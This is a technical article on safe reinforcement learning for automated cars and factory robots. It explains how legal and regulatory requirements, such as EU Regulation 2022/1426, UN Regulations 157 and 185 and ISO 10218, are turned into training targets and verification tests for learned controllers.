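# Safe reinforcement learning for automated vehicles and factory robots: writing behavioural requirements and turning them into training and verification targets

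## What strict adherence to rules means for a learned controller

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Developers of automated cars and factory robots use it because nobody can write down the right steering angle or grip for every situation. But some rules for these machines allow no exceptions. A car must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, and a robot arm must keep a set distance from the worker beside it. Safe reinforcement learning is a set of techniques for making a learned controller follow such rules, during training and in use. This is difficult largely because training aims for a high average score, while the rules apply on every occasion.

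### How reinforcement learning works

The textbook account, as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it, is a loop. At each step the controller receives a description of the situation, called the state: for a car, its own speed, the positions of other road users, the colour of the traffic light. It picks an action, such as braking gently. The function that picks the action is the policy, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The world then moves to a new state and the controller receives a reward, a number for how good or bad the last step was. One complete run, say a trip across town or the placing of one tablet in a test fixture, is an episode. The return adds up the rewards from a given step onward, with later ones usually counting for less:

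$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a car that loses 1 point for waiting in each of the next two steps and then earns 10 for getting through the junction has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. Training uses the return rather than the next reward alone because an action such as waiting can lose points at first and lead to a larger reward later.

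Training involves running many episodes and adjusting the policy so that actions with high returns become more likely. Finding these actions requires trying some whose outcomes are unknown, which would be reckless on a real road. Most training therefore takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the vehicle, the road and the other road users respond. Simulated crashes cause no injuries or damage, and thousands of copies of the simulator can run at once.

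Training maximises the expected return, which is the average return over the episodes the policy might meet. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the driving literature, states the objective in the same form. Suppose a hurried policy scores 10 points in 999 episodes out of 1,000, but runs a red light in the other and scores −500. Its average is 9.49. A careful policy that stops every time and scores 9 in every episode has an average of 9, so training favours the hurried one. If the designer increases the penalty for running the light until that episode scores below −990, the careful policy has the higher average.

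That fixes the ranking of these two policies, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy will stop at any particular red light, because training covers only a sample of situations. Suppose a light half hidden behind a truck appears once in a million episodes, and running it carries a penalty of 10,000 points. Running it every time would lower the average score by only 0.01 points, and a training run of 100,000 episodes has about a one in ten chance of including it. If the situation doesn't appear in training, the policy's behaviour there depends on how the network generalises from the situations that did.

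Measured results can also improve on average while individual failures remain. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, a driver-assistance program, to driving in scenes that neural networks reconstruct. Compared with a version trained offline, the final policy raised the average driving score in left turns by 0.30, to 0.72, and reduced the number of scenes in which the car left its route from 21 to 3 across all turns. But over three repetitions of the training, the final policy still had 44 front collisions for which it was at fault. Ten of these were in left turns, nine of them with crossing or oncoming traffic. On the road, the robotaxi company Waymo reports a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). This is a strong claim about the crash rate, but it does not show whether a particular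 car stopped at a particular light.

### From a sentence in the law to a test

A requirement is a statement in ordinary or legal language of what the machine must or must not do. A specification restates it precisely enough that someone can check a recorded run of the machine against it. Engineers first turn the specification into a training target, a quantity that learning increases or keeps below a limit. After training, they use it in a verification target, which is the specification together with the evidence that would count as meeting it, such as fewer than a stated number of violations in a stated set of test runs. The two targets often differ in form because training needs a number that can improve gradually, while a rule such as "do not cross the line" is either met or broken.

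The rule about red lights passes through these forms as follows. The wording and the numbers are illustrative.

| Form | The rule in that form |
|---|---|
| Legal sentence | A driver facing a steady red light must stop before the stop line. |
| Checkable condition | While the light for the car's lane is red, the front bumper does not pass over the line. |
| Penalty | Each crossing on red subtracts 1,000 points from the reward. |
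| Cost limit | Training counts crossings separately from the reward and caps their average at one per 100,000 approaches. |
| Blocked action | A second program, outside the policy, compares the distance to the line with the braking distance and brakes if the policy's choice would carry the car across. |
| Test | Engineers put the trained system through a large set of approaches and count the crossings. |

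Nearly every row of the table loses part of the rule or adds something to it. The checkable condition leaves out exceptions, such as when a police officer waves cars through or the law permits a turn on red. Under the penalty, a policy will still cross whenever crossing gains it more reward than the penalty takes away. The cost limit allows violations up to a cap, so a fleet that approaches a million red lights a day could cross ten times daily and stay within the limit in the table. Blocking the action applies the rule to each approach separately, but it works only if the car has detected the light and the braking distance is right for a wet road. The test covers only the approaches that the engineers thought to include.

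Verification checks that a controller meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification captures what people needed. A car can pass verification even though its specification fails validation, for instance if it follows a rule to stop at red lights while an officer at the junction is signalling it to move on. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a thesis on safety methods for autonomous systems, counts both verification and validation as fundamental to AI safety and describes the use of formal methods to prove mathematically that a model behaves correctly. Such a proof settles verification, but the people affected must still help determine whether the proven property is one they wanted.

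Whether meeting a specification satisfies the requirement also depends on assumptions about the world. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, take this idea from the requirements researchers Zave and Jackson, who wrote the relation as D, S ⊨ R, meaning that under the domain assumptions D, a machine that meets the specification S should satisfy the requirement R. In the paper's example, R is that pedestrians can cross safely, S is that the car detects the crossing and brakes, and D includes the crossing being visible. Bennaceur and colleagues varied the pedestrians and the weather in a simulator and found that the car sometimes failed to brake properly, including for small children, for people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They treated extreme fog differently, as a sign that nobody had set limits on the conditions in which the system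 was supposed to work. A missed pedestrian can therefore indicate either a bad detector or an assumption that was never written down, and the two need different repairs.

### Who sets the demands

A stakeholder is anyone who sets a demand on the machine's behaviour or bears its consequences. For a road vehicle, stakeholders include the legislators who write traffic law and the approval authorities who decide whether a vehicle may be sold or a fleet may operate. Manufacturers and fleet operators are responsible for the product. Passengers want to reach their destinations, and pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers share the road with the vehicle without having chosen to. Fire crews and police need cars to move out of their way, and school districts want every car to stop for a bus that is letting children off.

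These wishes conflict on ordinary trips. A car that waits five extra seconds at each of 20 junctions, to be sure that nobody is about to step out, benefits pedestrians but delays its passengers by 100 seconds and holds up everyone behind it. Bennaceur and colleagues model a similar conflict inside the braking system, where emergency braking may prevent smooth braking.

Makers and regulators can disagree even about what form a rule should take. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on its driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving. Tesla calls the resulting trajectories, which come from a continuous probabilistic optimisation, incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". The regulation in question is a United Nations text on driver-assistance systems. Tesla has an obvious interest in this argument,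 but it makes a fair technical point that nothing in a network trained this way corresponds to a clause an inspector could look up. The authority can still keep the clause, because it can check the car's recorded behaviour against a rule without finding the rule inside the network.

In a factory, the stakeholders are the workers near the robot and their representatives, the production manager, the robot's manufacturer, the integrator (the firm that builds the robot into the line) and the authorities responsible for safety at work. The standing conflict is between short cycle times and keeping the robot at a distance from people. AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese robot maker, reports that its G2 robots work alongside human operators at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, loading and unloading tablets at testing stations in about 19 to 20 seconds per operation. At 19.5 seconds, a robot completes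 about 185 operations an hour. If slowing down for people nearby added four seconds to each operation, it would complete about 153, a drop of 17 per cent. The production manager will therefore want the zone in which the robot slows down to be small, while the person working next to the arm may well want it larger.

AGIBOT reports throughput, downtime and success rate, but not contact forces or the distance kept from workers. Its success rate is "over 99%" at about 3,000 units a shift, which allows up to 30 failures per shift. That many may be acceptable when a failure is a badly placed tablet, but would not be if each failure broke a rule that protects workers' hands.

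Cano Córdoba notes that there is no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy or on who has the authority to define it, and that the parties stress different aspects, sometimes to serve their own interests.

### Where developers use reinforcement learning today

In road vehicles, reinforcement learning often follows imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded human driving. Yang and colleagues explain that a small lane-keeping error puts the car in a position that rarely occurs in the recordings, so the next error is larger and the car may end up off the road. They also note that imitation learning scores a path by its distance from the human's path, so a jerky drive and a smooth one can get the same score. Reinforcement learning is one of several remedies, and the survey lists limited evaluation on real vehicles among the field's problems.

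Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Electrek reproduced, list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage in the training of the driving network. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) has the same line for the June release. According to the fuller list in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, Tesla improved the handling of complex traffic lights, including stopping on yellow, by training on hard examples from its fleet, and it added rewards for "proactive safety" around small animals. In these entries of a line or two each, Tesla does not disclose the reward function, where the training takes place, or how often the car got a light wrong before and after the update.

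Waymo's account is longer but has similar gaps. It trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a second model, the Critic, gives feedback on the driving. It also feeds corrected versions of its fleet's poor driving back into training. A separate onboard layer checks the trajectories the driving model proposes. Waymo does not disclose what earns a reward or a penalty, or how much imitation learning precedes the reinforcement learning.

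All of this depends on the simulator. Waymo (2026) describes a newer one that generates camera and lidar data for situations its fleet never encountered. That helps with the earlier example of the hidden traffic light, if the generated scene behaves like a real one. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) states the same condition and reports that not all experts are convinced.

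Some developers train a policy from scratch in simulation, without imitation. *DriveZero* (2026) starts from random behaviour and runs up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 graphics processors. Recorded drives supply only the starting scenes and destinations. The reward combines serious safety events, arrival at the goal and softer measures of driving quality. Because the policy uses structured inputs, a further stage transfers its behaviour to a second network that takes only camera images as input. *OPTED* (2026) also trains a teacher by reinforcement learning, in a simulator that renders no images, and then uses it to train a camera-based network. In both cases, the network that would drive the car is a copy of the policy that learned from the reward, so it needs its own tests even if the teacher has been tested.

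Among companies, Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, comes closest to this. Its *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a driving policy trained through self-play, in which simulated cars, buses and pedestrians interact on real road layouts for billions of simulated hours overnight. Formal safety layers govern the safety-critical control. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* identifies the method as multi-agent reinforcement learning and quotes Shashua, the chief executive, calling it "fully productized". Mobileye does not disclose the reward or whether the policy is first trained by imitation.

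*OPTED* describes practical reinforcement learning for networks that drive directly from sensor data, at the scale needed for superhuman driving, as "yet to be demonstrated". This seems to conflict with the companies' reports that they use the method. The paper and the companies may both be right, since the companies publish no measurement in these accounts that separates the method's contribution from that of the rest of the system.

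Learning on the real machine is the least common arrangement in these accounts of road vehicles. The British company Wayve began that way. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes a first demonstration in which a system learned to drive in a day while a safety driver occasionally corrected it. Tesla and Waymo now collect examples from the road, which differs from letting a car try out actions in traffic.

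In 2025, AGIBOT ran a factory pilot with Longcheer in which robots learned new skills directly on the factory floor within tens of minutes, according to Payne (2025) in *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*. Payne repeats the company's claim that this was the first use of real-world reinforcement learning in industrial robotics, but *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (The Robot Report, 2025) describes it only as AGIBOT's own first on an active line. Ubergizmo (2025) reports that a trained robot learns again only when the product or the surroundings change, and that the company describes the setting as "near-production conditions" on a live line.

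Where a robot is trained matters a good deal for a rule that protects workers. A robot that learns on the factory floor tries untested actions there, so the rule has to hold from the first attempt and again at each product change. AGIBOT credits the deployment it announced in April 2026 to a combination of "simulation-based validation, RL, and on-device intelligence". It does not say whether the robots now working beside Longcheer's operators learned their task on that line or in a simulator.

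## Collecting the requirements for an automated vehicle

Engineers need the demands on an automated vehicle collected in one list before they can do much with them. The list draws on the rules for approving the vehicle, the traffic law of the place where it will drive, the manufacturer's own promises, and requests from cities, school districts, passengers and other road users. Each entry should record the original wording of the demand, who made it, where it applies and whether it is legally binding. This clerical work is easy to rush, but nobody will train or test for a rule that is missing from the list, so an omission can go unnoticed through every later step.

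### Where the demands come from

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles. It covers fully automated vehicles that work within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Member states can still regulate how these vehicles circulate and operate in traffic, so an operator with an approved vehicle may face further conditions in the country where it wants to run a service.

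A manufacturer's promises can become binding through the approval file, as they do for valet parking. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the manufacturer specifies the car's safety distance, its top speed (at most 30 km/h) and the smallest road user it can detect. Testers then place an object closer to the car's path than the declared distance and check that the car reacts. For example, the car must react to an object 80 centimetres from its path if the manufacturer declared one metre, but not if the manufacturer declared half a metre. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to promise little, and the approval authority, which sets the pass and fail criteria, has to challenge weak declarations.

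Requests from cities, schools and residents often have no legal force of their own, and some concern parts of the system other than the driving policy. For example, a school might ask that robotaxis stay out of its street while parents drop off children. The EU's definition of the driving task includes steering, braking, lane choice and overtaking, but excludes the choice of destinations and waypoints. The school's request therefore applies to the fleet's routing software, and training the driving policy cannot satisfy it. A request that cars pass the school at 20 km/h would apply to the driving policy.

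### Sorting the European approval rules

Annex II of Regulation 2022/1426 contains the performance requirements. The consolidated version of 24 March 2026 includes the 2026 amendment, which changed some definitions and added an annex on valet parking but did not change Annex II. Some clauses in Annex II are measurable as written, some need added parameters before they can be measured, and some depend on other laws.

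| Clause | What the vehicle must do | Kind | What the engineer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3.2 | Keep combined horizontal acceleration within 2.4 m/s², and its rate of change within 5 m/s³, if occupants may stand or ride unrestrained | Measurable as written | Where to measure and how to smooth the signal |
| 5.1 | Aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s² when stopping for minimal risk | Measurable as written | How often the car may miss the aim |
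| 1.1.2(b) | Maintain "appropriate distances" from other road users | Needs parameters | A distance or time gap for each speed, road user and road surface |
| 1.1.2(c) | Adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow | Needs parameters | A measure of disruption and a limit on it |
| 1.1.2(a) | Drive at safe speeds and respect speed limits | Needs parameters; depends on other law | A safe speed for each situation, and the legal limits |
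| 1.3 | Comply with the traffic rules of the country of operation | Depends on other law | The rules themselves, place by place |
| 2.1.4 | Switch on the hazard lights automatically, as traffic rules require | Depends on other law | When the law of the place requires them |

Even the measurable clauses need care. The limit of 2.4 m/s² applies to lateral and longitudinal acceleration combined. A shuttle that brakes at 2.0 m/s² while cornering at 1.5 m/s² keeps each value below the limit, but the combined acceleration is √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5 m/s², which exceeds it. An engineer who specifies a separate limit for each direction will miss this violation. The clause applies only where there are no specific traffic rules, and it allows higher values when the risk justifies them, such as in an emergency.

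The figure of 4.0 m/s² is qualified by the words "with an aim of". UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, treats "shall", "shall aim to" and "shall be designed to" as different kinds of requirement, and the list should keep such words. Shortening the clause to "brake at no more than 4.0 m/s²" turns the aim into a limit, so a single test run at 4.1 m/s² will count as a failure.

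Both deceleration figures can also apply to the same vehicle. A shuttle with standing passengers needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h at 4.0 m/s², and about 40 metres at 2.4 m/s². If it stops because a brake is failing, the exception for emergencies clearly applies. It is less clear that the exception applies when the shuttle stops because heavy rain has taken it outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work. The list should record this as a question for the approval authority so that it isn't left to a programmer to decide.

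Annex III of the same regulation supplies some parameters for the clauses that need them. When an automated vehicle crosses the path of traffic that has priority, it must leave enough time for that traffic to react in 1.5 seconds and brake at no more than 3 m/s². A car approaching at 50 km/h would then need about 53 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 3.8 seconds at its initial speed. When travelling at up to 60 km/h, the automated vehicle must also avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. A manufacturer may use other parameters if it documents its assumptions and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

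These numbers do not fully define an appropriate distance. Annex III requires the vehicle to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can. If both drive at 50 km/h, the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s², and the automated vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after an effective delay of a quarter of a second, a gap of about 9 metres is just enough to avoid a collision. That is roughly 0.6 seconds of travel, and most people would call it tailgating. Other drivers and passengers expect a larger distance, which has to be determined from another source, such as national guidance, studies of careful drivers or the people in the car.

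Crash data provide some evidence on which quantity to measure. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a European Commission analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes recorded in ordinary driving. Each measure was scored by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures are useful by this standard, but the scores do not determine where an engineer should put the threshold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has also published guidance on interpreting the regulation's clauses and on the evidence for each.

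The clause on traffic rules is one sentence long but covers all of a country's traffic law. Irvine (2023), who worked on a structured language for writing traffic rules, argues that an automated vehicle has to be verified against those rules as well as its functional requirements. The rules vary a lot between countries. In Germany, drivers may pass a school bus standing at a stop with its hazard lights on, but only at walking speed. In the United States, they must generally stop and wait while the bus has its stop arm out. A developer who uses the requirement "be careful around school buses" in both markets captures neither rule.

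At least one clause fits none of the three kinds. It forbids the system from weighing people by their personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. Because it restricts how the system decides, a recording of a single trip can't show whether the vehicle broke it. Testers could check a learned policy by running pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in, say, a pedestrian's apparent age, and seeing whether the vehicle's choice changes.

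### The two United Nations texts

The worldwide rules leave even more of the numbers to the manufacturer. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation, No. 26. It adopted two so that the same technical requirements would fall under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Members of the 1998 Agreement, such as the United States, must each bring a global regulation into their own law before it is binding there.

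The texts mostly require evidence and procedure. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the life of the automated driving system, show that their test environments (including virtual ones) are credible, demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring and reporting on its performance after deployment. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

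Driving is also subject to requirements, but they are general. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes the draft global regulation as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to the analysis, the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no technology.

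The UN drafts deliberately rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Japan's representative described them this way to WP.29, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The European Commission uses a similar mix in its own regulation because, it says, these systems are so complex that tests and performance limits need to be supplemented by the manufacturer's documentation. For example, a traffic scene with ten features, each of which can take five values, has about 9.8 million combinations, too many for any authority to write a limit for each one. Industry bodies add that this approach leaves room for innovation.

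Because the clauses are general, two authorities could look at similar evidence and reach different conclusions, and a developer gets no number to train towards. A guidance and interpretation document is meant to help with the first problem. The version dated 13 November 2026, listed for WP.29's session that month, covers the driving requirements, the structure of the safety case and monitoring after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a spring 2026 draft described the document as adding no new obligations, so it can explain what an authority might accept as evidence but can't turn a general clause into a numerical limit.

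Proposed changes to two of these clauses show how much the wording matters. *ADS: Clarification on crash causation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises a proposal by SAE International, an engineering society, to clarify what it means to cause a collision. After a collision in its real-world testing or in confirmatory testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show how it had dealt with the causes before approval. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs replaced "require other road users" with "may technically require other road users" in the guidance for another clause, on unreasonable disruption to traffic. This small edit may determine whether a merge counts against the vehicle when it makes another driver ease off the accelerator.

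End-to-end systems, which are trained as a single model to turn camera images into driving decisions, pose a further difficulty. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group identify the issues these systems raise, discuss whether they need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. Its concerns include limited insight into how such a model makes decisions, difficulty reproducing its behaviour, and difficulty tracing causes after an accident. This last problem would make it harder for a manufacturer to meet any requirement to identify a root cause.

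WP.29's members established the global regulation on 24 June 2026. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, voted in favour, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of it on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object by 30 January 2027. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption. A requirements list drawn up before it is adopted should mark it as pending.

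In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed both texts but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. That seems right for anyone compiling requirements. An approval under No. 185 would show that an authority accepted the manufacturer's argument, but the demands behind that argument would still have to come from the list of requirements.

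### A lane-keeping rule with a formula

An older text shows the alternative. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without further commands from the driver. One of the situations it covers is the cut-in, where another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The system must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision (TTC) at that moment satisfies

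$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where v_rel is the speed at which the automated car is closing on the other. TTC is the gap divided by that speed, so it gives the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

The formula is based on braking distance. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v_rel²/12 metres to lose its excess speed, and dividing by v_rel converts this distance to a time, v_rel/12. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before braking takes full effect. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. At this speed, the rule requires the system to avoid a car that cuts in 12 metres ahead, but not one that cuts in 11 metres ahead.

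Developers can use a rule like this directly in a simulator by generating cut-ins on both sides of the threshold and counting every collision above it as a violation. Wagner, of the German Aerospace Centre, describes the first steps towards adding a lane-keeping system of this kind to SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, as a driver model.

The constants depend on negotiation as well as physics. The formula's terms were still an open item in February 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020). The EU's rules for driverless vehicles use a cut-in formula of the same form with different constants, and the values in their table imply a delay of 0.25 seconds. At 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.08 seconds, or 10.8 metres. If another vehicle cuts in 11.3 metres ahead, the automated vehicle has a duty to avoid a collision under the EU's rules but not under Regulation No. 157. With standing or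 unbelted passengers, the EU formula assumes braking at only 2.4 m/s², and the threshold rises to 2.24 seconds. This braking is gentler on the passengers, but it means that a shuttle carrying them has no firm duty to avoid many cut-ins that a car would have to avoid.

The EU regulation also applies these thresholds in all environmental conditions. No car can brake at 6 m/s² on packed snow, so a manufacturer has to keep the vehicle out of such conditions or make it drive slowly enough that it closes on other vehicles at lower speeds. The clause about cut-ins therefore also restricts where and how fast the vehicle may drive.

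Besides the formula, Regulation No. 157 includes an annex describing two independent models of a "competent and careful" driver, which manufacturers and authorities can use for guidance on whether a collision was preventable (Olleja, 2025). The models may disagree on some cut-ins, so the project should record in its requirements list which one it uses and why.

### National rules on driving behaviour

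Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government called for evidence on their content in 2025. Until ministers issue the statement, developers preparing for British roads can work from the Act's safety aim and existing traffic law.

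In the United States, states and, within limits, cities make traffic law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, asked for public comments on the draft global regulation in January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), after a vote in favour each party is expected to start the process of incorporating some or all of the text, or to state in writing why it can't. NHTSA's own work on driving behaviour is voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments on topics for an update, including behavioural competencies, work zones, interactions with emergency responders and compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, so a developer can't count on a federal list of required driving behaviours before then.

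China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's corresponding national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more specific provisions. A manufacturer that sells in all these markets will therefore need separate entries for what looks like the same requirement.

### Changing a requirement through a definition

Stakeholders outside government and industry can also influence these texts, and proposing a change to a definition is an efficient way to do so. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the interests of animals and other non-human minds, proposed including animals in the UN regulation's definition of "other road user". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reproduces the discussion.

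The change would have been short, but a definition applies wherever the term appears. If a regulation requires a vehicle to keep its distance from other road users, a wider definition extends that duty to dogs, deer and hedgehogs without changing the clause. The other experts noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant, since one of its tables lists animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some called the definition critical and asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the proposal to a meeting in Brussels in July 2026, after the June vote on the regulation.

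The objection about insects is fair, though a size threshold or a list of species could answer it. The reply that a table already covers animals is weaker. A table of behaviours lists events for the developer to consider, while a definition can create a duty towards the animal. For example, the EU regulation's example table of objects lists four kinds of animal event, such as an animal moving into the lane, but the table beside it pairs 16 events with the vehicle's response, and none of them involves an animal. A manufacturer can close such a gap voluntarily, as Tesla did when it rewarded caution around small animals, but it can also drop the reward in the next release.

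### Listing behaviours systematically

Those two tables belong to a method for finding requirements that don't appear in any single clause. The developer starts with the ODD and lists the objects in it, such as vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, signs and debris. The developer then writes down what each object might do and assigns a response to each event, using the regulation's performance requirements and the country's traffic rules. For a pedestrian on a crossing, the example response is to yield, decelerate and stop. The European Commission also separates nominal (ordinary) scenarios from critical scenarios, such as low sun blinding a camera, and failure scenarios, in which a component breaks.

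DGITM (2025), the transport directorate of the French ministry, reports that administrations and technical organisations imagined scenarios together in workshops, and that their lists went beyond the existing ones. For collision avoidance and politeness between two vehicles, the directorate recommends first combining the characteristics of the two participants and then adapting the result to different roads. For example, five manoeuvres by the automated car and ten by the other vehicle give 50 pairs to consider. For scenes that call for general caution, it recommends describing the scene first and then adding the car's manoeuvre.

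Any such taxonomy has gaps. The EU's example table includes school zones among its traffic signs and signals, but the only vehicle signals it lists are direction indicators. A developer who relied on it for a product in the United States would miss the stop arm of a school bus, and robotaxis there have driven past stopped school buses. This is a good reason to ask people who know the streets, such as bus drivers, crossing guards and fire crews, what is missing from the finished list.

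### How the list goes wrong

A company can easily miss local rules if it collects a region's traffic law once and then expands from city to city. New York State generally lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign allows it. A car given only the state rule will pass all its tests and break the law at junctions throughout the city. The violations will cluster there while the same software does well elsewhere. The manufacturer may take a while to notice, and may first hear of the problem from the police, because Annex II requires vehicles to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and aborted lane changes, but not broken traffic rules.

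Requirements can also stay vague throughout a project. "Appropriate distances" in the regulation becomes a "safe distance" in the product requirement and "safe following behaviour" in the test plan. Each document refers correctly to the one before it, so an audit of the references finds no error. A simple check is to give two engineers the same recording and ask whether the car complied. If it followed another car at 50 km/h with a gap of 20 metres, it was 1.4 seconds behind. The engineers will disagree if one assumes a minimum gap of one second and the other assumes two.

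A detailed description of the ODD can be mistaken for a set of requirements. The conditions that Annex II says a vehicle must recognise include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, type of road and geographical area. These all concern where and when the vehicle may drive. A developer could specify "two-lane urban roads in daylight, up to 50 km/h" without writing down what the vehicle must do for a school bus on such a road. If the vehicle then drives past the bus, it is still inside its ODD and no component has failed, so neither the check on its operating conditions nor the fault monitor raises an alarm. Developers can avoid this by writing down the behaviour that each condition calls for. If the area includes school bus routes, the requirements need to include the local rule for stopping, the distance at which the car must recognise the bus's signals, and the point at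 which it may drive on.

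## Collecting the requirements for a factory robot

A factory robot needs a list of requirements, as a car does, but it has no equivalent of the highway code. Most of the detailed requirements come from the international standard ISO 10218 and an assessment of the particular workplace. Two identical robots in the same building can therefore have different requirements, for example because one hands parts to a person and the other works behind a fence.

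### Who sets the demands

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, in two parts. Part 1 is for the robot's maker and treats the robot as partly completed machinery, since an arm can't do anything useful until it has a gripper and a task. ISO (2025) says the document is relevant to robot makers, integrators and health and safety bodies. These bodies include market-surveillance authorities, which check products on the market and can order unsafe ones withdrawn. ISO separately lists employers, trade unions and maintenance firms among those whom the resulting level of safety can affect. All these groups had the chance to take part in the drafting, but an integrator still needs to find out how people work at a particular station.

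Part 2 (ISO, 2025) is for the integrator. It assumes that the public has restricted or no access to the workplace and that operators are working adults. A school group touring the factory falls outside these assumptions, so the employer needs a separate rule for visitors.

The three parties depend on each other's figures. The maker states how quickly the arm stops and how reliable its safety functions are, and the integrator uses these figures to lay out the cell. The employer has to keep the cell as the integrator designed it. If a supervisor moves a workbench half a metre closer to the arm to save floor space, the integrator's distances are no longer correct, even though the robot is unchanged.

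Standards aren't laws, but inspectors often use them to decide what to accept. The European standards body CEN approved Part 2 on 3 January 2025, according to CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), and CEN's members must adopt the text unaltered as a national standard. Under EU product law, a machine that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, so the requirements list should record whether it has. The United States and Canada adopted the previous edition as R15.06 and Z434, and Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports work on adopting the new one.

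### From risk assessment to a protective measure

The integrator starts with a risk assessment of the whole application, which includes the robot, the gripper, the workpiece, the task program and the supporting machines. The assessment follows ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk. The integrator sets out how people will use the machine, lists what could hurt them, estimates how badly and how often, and decides which risks to reduce. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and finds that the list of tasks to consider grew from 10 to 22. The list now runs from commissioning through software integration to disposal.

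The longer list helps because people rarely get hurt doing only what is in the production plan. At a station where a robot loads tablets into a test fixture, the plan may list only loading and unloading, but the operator also clears jammed tablets by reaching into the fixture while the robot is waiting to resume. Operators who do this every shift will mention it if asked. The standard also covers misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, and reaching past a stopped arm is a likely example.

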